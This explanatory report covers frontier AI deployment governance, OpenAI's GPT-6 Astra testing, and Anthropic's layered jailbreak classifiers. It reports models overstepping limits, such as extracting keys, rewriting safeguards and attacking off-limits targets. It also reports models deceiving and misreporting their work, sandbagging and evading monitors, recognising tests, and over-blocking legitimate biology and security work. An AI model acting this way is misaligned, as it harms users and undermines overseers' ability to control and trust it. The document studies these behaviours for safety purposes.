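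The first two move the precautions earlier. A provider can build an advanced model first and test it before release, but for a frontier model the Partnership wants an account of what might go wrong before the provider pays to build it, when plans are still easy to change. The Partnership calls responsible iteration an emerging and less-explored safeguard, so this advice rests more on reasoning than on a record of success.

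Other practices are recommended for an advanced model but become part of the minimum for a frontier one, such as choosing red teamers who are independent and have an incentive to find flaws. The wording on outside evaluators also matters, because without it a provider could count a few days of access to a chat interface as controlled access.

Public reporting becomes looser, however, because a frontier provider may hold back parts of the ingredient list if publishing them carries "sufficient risk of harm". Some exception is reasonable, since details of how a dangerous model works could help others build one. But the Partnership doesn't define "sufficient", and it leaves the decision to the provider, which also has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

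The criterion about acting in the world creates a timing problem. A provider may build a chatbot as an advanced model and decide a year after release to let it send emails or run commands. The model then becomes frontier, but its pre-systems card was due before research began, and going through the guidelines again can't make up for the missed step.

If the same provider wanted to publish a frontier model's weights, it would get no list. The Partnership advises it to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and says open access may become viable once adequate safeguards exist. This caution is defensible, but it leaves a company determined to publish anyway with no minimum set of practices to follow. In November 2024 the Partnership issued separate checklists for three combinations of model and release, none of which covered open frontier models.

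The checklist for closed frontier models has a different weakness, which is that it has no guideline on monitoring or incident reporting. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the post that introduced the three checklists, applies this one to models that a company builds directly into its products without releasing them, and compares them to recommender systems. The omission would make some sense if only the developers could use the model, but millions of people may use such a product.

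### A frontier that moves

The Partnership put GPT-4, the leading model when the guidance came out, in the advanced class. It wrote its strictest list of practices for the next generation of models.

Defining "frontier" against the current state of the art means a model's class can depend on what competitors have done. Suppose one company offers hosted access to a model far ahead of all others, and six months later a second company matches it. The second model can do just as much damage, but it doesn't go beyond the state of the art. Unless another criterion applies, the second company may treat its model as advanced, skip the pre-systems card and publish the weights with a complete checklist to follow. A company that improves its models in small steps might also never release one that is "significantly" ahead, much as each stage of GPT-2 looked harmless next to the one before.

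This has a reasonable defence, because one more model with an already available capability adds less danger than the first did. Partnership on AI argued in *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to a US government agency, that open models should face special measures only where they pose some "differential or marginal risk", meaning harm beyond what other models already make possible. But in the example, the marginal risk could be large, because the first model sits behind filters and account checks while the second is a file that anyone can alter. A capability threshold, which ties stronger safeguards to a set level of dangerous ability, would treat the two models alike.

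By contrast, the criterion about acting in the world doesn't depend on competitors, and it covers more and more ordinary products as companies give their models more tools. A small model that only books appointments would have to follow all 22 guidelines, including assessing severe labour-market risks. The frontier checklist in Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* adds the term "agentic AI" to this criterion but relaxes the rule for applying it. Under the 2024 wording, a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the criteria. This keeps the booking assistant out of the frontier class, but it also lets the provider of a much more dangerous agent argue that its model belongs in the lower class.

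### Minimum practices without a pass mark

The baseline practices specify what a provider should do but rarely how well. For instance, a provider should test for fairness, but the Partnership names no measure of fairness or minimum score. A provider should also write guidelines on when not to release a model, but it chooses the conditions itself. A company can therefore claim to have met the minimum whether it commissions a week of red teaming or spends six months on it.

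The guideline on data workers is a rare exception. Under it, providers should pay these workers above the local living wage, or hire vendors that do. An outsider could check compliance by comparing the wage with a published figure. There is no similar benchmark for the safety tests. Partnership on AI acknowledges that the guidelines are not a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation, and in 2023 the field had few agreed tests. Still, when a provider says it follows the guidance, a downstream developer learns little about whether the model is safe enough for a clinic.

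The guidance is also voluntary, as Partnership on AI (2023) said at the launch. No regulator enforces it, and a provider that ignores it faces consequences only if customers or the public care.

### The case for a living document

The Partnership defends the flexibility as deliberate. The technology and the law were both changing quickly, and it wanted practices that would stay useful to providers as they changed. Srikumar pointed to the growing variety of ways to deploy models and to open questions about how companies would make money from them and how the models would affect the world. Fixed tests written in 2023 might have been out of date within a year. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee, called for urgent regulation of documented harms, but saw a use for the guidance where a model has no particular application yet and so doesn't clearly fall under any rule.

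In its advice to the EU, the Partnership also argued that a research demonstration doesn't need the same protections as a product that could affect millions of people. A single standard would either burden university groups with work that protects nobody or require too little of large companies. The capability classes and release types are meant to avoid both problems, and they do so fairly well for models that fit them.

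The text has also changed at least once in response to criticism. Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* acknowledged in April 2024 that the original version covered only the organisations that train and release models. Public commenters made the same point, and the Partnership published expanded advice for others in the chain that July, followed by the checklists in November.

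Revision then seems to have slowed. In August 2026 the project page, Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, listed six posts, the latest from 26 November 2024. Related work continued elsewhere, including Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, which builds on the guidance. Slow revision matters more for a flexible document than for a rigid one. If a definition of "frontier" refers to the current state of the art, somebody has to keep deciding what that is, or each provider will decide for itself.

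It is easier to find evidence that the guidance was recognized than that companies used it. The guidance appears in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and senior people at Meta and Microsoft praised it at the launch, but neither shows that a company tested a model differently or delayed a release. The Partnership planned yearly case examples or public reports on how the framework worked in practice, which could have supplied such evidence.

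The closest thing to a measure of uptake covers only information sharing after deployment. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) summarises a later Partnership study. It found that several leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest were slow to adopt the practices. The leading organisations may have acted for their own reasons, such as new laws or pressure from customers.

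## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

Under Partnership on AI's guidance, a provider tests its model, but no test result obliges it to withhold the model. Several large developers have tried to fill this gap with their own rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, which rely on capability thresholds.

Under such a framework, the company typically names the abilities it considers dangerous and defines thresholds for them, ideally before any of its models comes close to them. It then tests each new model against the thresholds. If the model crosses one, staff judge whether the safeguards are good enough for that level, and senior people decide whether to release the model, restrict it or withhold it. When it releases a model, the company publishes a system card, a report on the tests, risks and safeguards.

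### Turning a danger into a test score

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that do AI research. It uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), High in biology means a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Critical means it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a human.

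In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find flaws that nobody knew about ("zero-days"), of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal.

Nobody can test the biological definitions directly, since that would mean asking a novice to make a pathogen. OpenAI uses stand-ins and sets an "indicative threshold" for each. It supposes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so its tests for High ask the model to work out why an experiment failed. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

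| Test | Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols (108) | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols (156) | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

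The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions. In the hands-on test, Astra refused or only partly answered 16 of the 60 questions. It might have known all 16 answers or none of them, so its real score is between 63% and 90%, a range that includes the threshold. OpenAI uses the higher figure, counts three of the four tests as passed and treats Astra as High. That seems the right way to err, since underestimating Astra could do far more harm than adding some unnecessary safeguards.

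The threshold for Critical is less settled. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, such as predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. The closest result was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says choosing a threshold for the other three tests was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the methods and the thresholds.

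After the tests, OpenAI's staff write an internal report on the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the model is safe enough to release, even though the company also wants to sell it. OpenAI publishes a summary instead of the full report, which contains details that could help attackers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, tied each capability threshold to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The 2024 version left the decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer.

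Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic built it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The new version also dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

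A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the dangerous models still arrive and the careful developer has less influence over what happens next. But the old promise depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, which its staff could examine. The new one also depends on how far ahead of its rivals the company is, which it has to estimate without seeing inside their laboratories. The promise also no longer applies in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners, and if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause.

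In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on safety grounds. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had delays of its own that November. These events are weak evidence about the two companies' frameworks, since OpenAI had a new model with alarming test results and had just dealt with a serious security incident.

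Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks more systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the process. Twelve companies' frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would tolerate or named a level of capability at which it would stop development. The scores are for documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Still, the lack of a stopping point is a real shortcoming, and Anthropic's later rewrite weakened its own commitment to stop.

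### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level during development as well as before release, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the laboratory.

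OpenAI also stopped some training of its most advanced models for two weeks after its experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first of the company's models to do so.

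The evidence varied in quality. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected that the model was partly working from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and attacked that instead. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public after its training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

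OpenAI's security experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, both well protected. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had an attack that broke out of the browser's protective layer, though the experts found that the copy used in the test lacked some of the official release's defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system, it worked out within 12 hours how an ordinary user could gain full control.

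Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-style challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. To its credit, OpenAI did not use this to argue that Astra was still only High, even though the definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems.

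### Safeguards and what OpenAI withheld

Once a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has to guard against malicious users getting the model's help with an attack and against the model doing something harmful that nobody asked for.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. On a set of hostile prompts about cyberattacks, written to defeat earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Because some hostile prompts still got past the model, OpenAI adds filters and account checks. Four private companies tried to defeat all these safeguards together, with feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company added countermeasures. OpenAI accepts that some jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind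 and aims to make them hard to find.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

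This differs from OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 in 2019, when the public had no access to the larger model. With Astra, the public uses a model that has the dangerous ability, and refusal training and filters are meant to block access to that ability. Ordinary customers can still benefit from everything else the model can do, but safety depends on those safeguards working.

OpenAI needed different tests for the second route to harm, a model that oversteps its instructions. It ran most of them with its outer safeguards switched off to see how the model behaved by itself.

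| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems planted as bait during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user's permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
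| Serious flags in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | 73 | 34 |

The remaining failures occurred during ordinary tasks. One user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another asked for an emergency fix, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that was blocking the fix.

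Astra's results were worse in one area, how well its reasoning can be monitored. Models like Astra write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and automated monitors check it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra reveals less incriminating information in this text than GPT-5.6 Sol did and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI released it anyway on the grounds that it was less likely to break rules in the first place, but this argument holds only if the behaviour tests are reliable.

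### Why a test can miss something

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested a near-final version of Astra for three days, with access to its chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra also wrote that it was probably being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

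A model that recognises a test may behave as the testers want and then act differently in real use. OpenAI tried to avoid this by taking real coding tasks from its staff and letting Astra continue them in a simulation. Astra still showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. OpenAI then excluded every case in which Astra or its predecessor showed such signs, and Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor in the remaining cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion only removes cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

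The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Astra sometimes went after outside targets during testing, which OpenAI's own tests had not found. AISI gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets, for instance by writing malicious code for an open-source project or inventing identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) adds that AISI found Astra more likely to carry out such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test with planted bait had suggested the opposite.

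Here too, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes this. But AISI notes that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can therefore make its behaviour look better or worse than it would be outside a test.

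On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of attacks on two planted services showed little about other situations. OpenAI was right to clarify this, but doing so at launch would have been better.

Short testing periods make rare failures hard to detect. Suppose a model falsifies data in 17 of 10,000 runs and a tester has time for only 100. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.9983<sup>100</sup>, or about 84%. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). So 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, which would be intolerable in a product that handles millions of tasks. AISI also lacked the time to finish its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

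Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do (weak elicitation). A model that fails a task can sometimes succeed with the right prompt, better tools or more time. Astra's first browser attack took 29 hours, with up to 64 copies of the model running, so a test that ended after a day would have missed this ability. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do. For some tests, it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

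Deciding whether to release a model starts with measuring what it can do, and those measurements can be too low if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment isn't evidence that it would sandbag unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that if the model did try to sandbag covertly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

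### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before release

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

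The reported reasons concern how the model behaved, not a new level of dangerous ability. According to Mint, Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", the habit of slacking when a task gets difficult. OpenAI wanted a more persistent model, but persistence and overstepping are closely related. An agent that keeps looking for a way past an obstacle is useful when the obstacle is a bug and dangerous when it is a missing permission. (Three days earlier, on 25 September, OpenAI had also disclosed that a research model had got round network restrictions during training, but that was a different model.)

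GPT-6.1 is the clearest case so far of behaviour tests stopping a release, and OpenAI lost a product on the eve of its developer conference as a result. It is less clear what standard the model failed to meet. Astra, which was released, had worked around warnings in 19% of runs on one test, and the press accounts give no comparable figure for GPT-6.1. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so the public learns much less about a model that fails than about one that passes, although other developers would probably learn more from the failure.

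### Government review before release

In the United States, the government can also examine a model before its public release if the provider agrees. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the order's aims include securing government and private computer systems and protecting American intellectual property from theft. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), thinks the order was a reaction to the cyber risks of the newest models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, noted that it was a marked change for an administration that had favoured leaving the industry alone.

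Under the order, agencies set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. That would be ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. But the order expressly creates no licence, permit or clearance requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A company can decline the review, or accept it and release the model regardless of what the reviewers find.

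Even without a formal veto, officials can gain influence over who gets a model. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a restricted preview and objected to officials choosing the customers. The case for involving officials is that the government may know which power companies or banks are under threat and should get a powerful defensive tool first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in objecting, but the objection is a good one. Choosing customers goes well beyond testing a model, because it gives officials a say in which firms get a commercial advantage and gives firms hoping for access a reason not to criticise those officials.

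The current review process is largely hidden from the public. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the text, outsiders can't check which models the framework covers, what reviewers test or who sees the results.

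The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Superintelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which carries Associated Press reporting, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent head, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more money and attention.

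On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring describe the accord as a lighter approach than the June order, and Trump called it self-policing. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting high-stakes AI based only on trust in institutions, without evidence that others can verify.

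A bill introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models, along with their safety tests and deployment plans, before a first release or after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer thinks private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed NSA would end up approving models by default.

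## Controlling who can use a hosted model, and for what

A provider that hosts its model can still decide what each user gets from it, request by request. Suppose the clinic's assistant runs on a hosted model, and an engineer at the software firm that makes the assistant finds an unfamiliar script in a package her product depends on. She suspects the script steals passwords and asks the model to explain step by step how it works. Someone who wanted to copy the script could send the same message.

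### One request, layer by layer

The provider can check the engineer's request at several points:

1. Account. The provider has the firm's contact and payment details, but these reveal little about the engineer. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so the ban in effect shut out everyone, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.
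2. Use policy. The firm has agreed to rules that forbid uses such as writing malicious software. The rules block nothing by themselves, but they give the provider grounds to act later.
3. Input classifier. A classifier is a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. This one checks the engineer's message before the main model replies.
4. Trained refusal. The main model may itself decline to answer.
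5. Output classifier. Another classifier checks the answer while the model is producing it, and can cut it off in the middle.
6. Logging. The provider stores the request and the answer. For its most capable models, Anthropic requires 30 days of storage, partly to catch attacks that someone spreads over many requests. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every occasion on which an employee looks at it.
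7. Review and suspension. Staff or automated tools examine suspicious conversations, and the provider can restrict or close the account.

Refusal training and classifiers can stop an answer from reaching the user, whereas a reviewer usually sees it after the user has. Review still helps against someone who needs dozens of answers over several weeks, because the provider can close the account before they get them all.

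The input classifier may block the engineer's request. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its writer asked the coding tool Claude Code to explain a malicious script much like the engineer's, and got a policy notice with a link to a programme for verified security professionals. The script belonged to a worm that targeted Claude Code. This is one person's account, partly from memory, but arithmetic explains why classifiers produce many such cases.

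### Layers that fail together

Providers use several layers of safeguards because each one misses something. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice usually covers a hole in the one before it.

If each of three layers misses one dangerous request in ten and the misses are independent, only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three. If all three layers miss the same requests, one in ten gets through and the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems fall somewhere in between. Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to miss some of the same requests, and an attacker who keeps rewording a request is searching for a version that both miss.

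Layers of safeguards also share ordinary software, which can have bugs. During one of Anthropic's tests, the output classifier flagged the harmful answers an attacker had elicited, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens before the answer stopped, so the attacker seemed to have beaten the whole system.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts that human testers had written to attack the complete system. Without any safeguards, 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training probably does better against everyday requests, since these testers were trying hard to get past it.

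### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The classifiers in that experiment came from a method that Anthropic developed to defend against universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a beginner would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

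The method starts from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers of both kinds, software paraphrases and translates them, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples. Without the permitted examples, the classifiers block too much.

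After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it is generated, but a single false alarm will cut off a harmless answer.

Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best tester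 answered six questions across all attempts.

The researchers use that result in a simple model of a long project, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. The real protection is probably weaker, because an attacker could look up the missing steps elsewhere.

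The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. A later system in the paper, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone, but no human testers attacked it. Neither system was therefore shown both to withstand thousands of hours of human attack and to add few refusals for ordinary users.

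A later system came much closer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first found that the older design was weaker than the original test had suggested. Its output classifier scored answers without the questions that prompted them, so it could miss an answer whose meaning depended on the question. The researchers made three changes:

- An exchange classifier scores the question and answer together. It costs half as much again as the older system.
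- A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The cheap check can afford many false alarms because it doesn't block anything by itself.
- A linear probe replaces the cheap check in the final version. As the main model works, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up, which costs almost nothing because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

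The final version sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe and classifier scores as *z* = 0.55*z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45*z*<sub>classifier</sub>. A higher *z* means the exchange looks more harmful.

The probe also makes the layers more independent. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. The probe probably has this advantage because it uses the main model's activations, while the classifiers use the text.

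| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A flaw counted as serious if testers used it to get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak.

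The cost saving is convincing, but the security gain over the cascade is less so because testers found so few serious flaws. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 serious flaws on average, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time by chance. Specialists outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a clean bounty result doesn't rule out success by a better-equipped attacker.

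### Forty thousand harmless requests

Classifiers have the same trouble with rare events as OpenAI's GPT-2 detector. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 405 would be dangerous. At two minutes per blocked request, staff would need more than 1,300 hours to review them all.

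At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final version, the same service would wrongly block about 5,000 requests. That is a big improvement, but the service would still block about 50 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

These errors fall unevenly across users. Suppose biologists and security engineers send 100,000 of the 10 million requests and receive half of the 40,000 wrongful blocks. They would have 20% of their requests wrongly blocked, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. The people with the best reasons to ask about viruses or malicious software would find the service close to unusable, even though the average error rate looks harmless. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in wrongful refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

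Anthropic accepted an extreme version of this trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), it chose to block almost all biology questions at launch rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. It rewrote the classifier's constitution that summer, and biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable could then give patients more help with their lab results and doctors more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology or drug development.

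Beneficial and harmful biology projects are hard to tell apart because they share steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. The same problem arises in computer security. Anthropic acknowledged that after it tightened Fable's cyber classifier, the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

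Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, which reduces the disruption to users. The weaker model is nearly as useful to a student revising for an exam, but it doesn't give a vaccine researcher the biology capabilities she wanted from the stronger one.

Better classifiers can reduce these errors but can't eliminate them, because the engineer and the attacker may send identical messages. To tell the two users apart, the provider has to know something about them, so trusted access depends on vetting users.

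### Three strategies for favouring defenders

In 2025, policy researchers proposed using access to AI deliberately to give cyber defenders an advantage, an approach they called differential access. If a provider refuses everyone, defenders go without tools that attackers may get anyway from open-weight models, by theft or by building their own. The proposal offers three strategies, for models of increasing danger:

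- Promote access. The provider makes the capability widely available and encourages defenders to use it, for instance through early access or subsidies. It may publish the weights. This suits capabilities that add little risk, such as those that open models already have.
- Manage access. The provider checks who its customers are, gives different groups different capabilities and monitors use. More defenders benefit than under a near-total ban, but the checks are complicated to run and may put people off.
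- Deny by default. Only a few thoroughly vetted defenders get access, under tight security and constant monitoring. This suits capabilities that could give an attacker the powers of a state, and it gives up much of the benefit of wide use.

Even the strictest strategy gives some defenders access. Which defenders get it depends on what the model can do, how securely they can use it, and how many other people depend on them. These criteria can conflict. For example, a small hospital is critical to its patients but may have nobody who can guard a powerful hacking tool. The model's operator could then test the hospital's systems and share the findings, so the hospital benefits without getting access.

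### Project Glasswing

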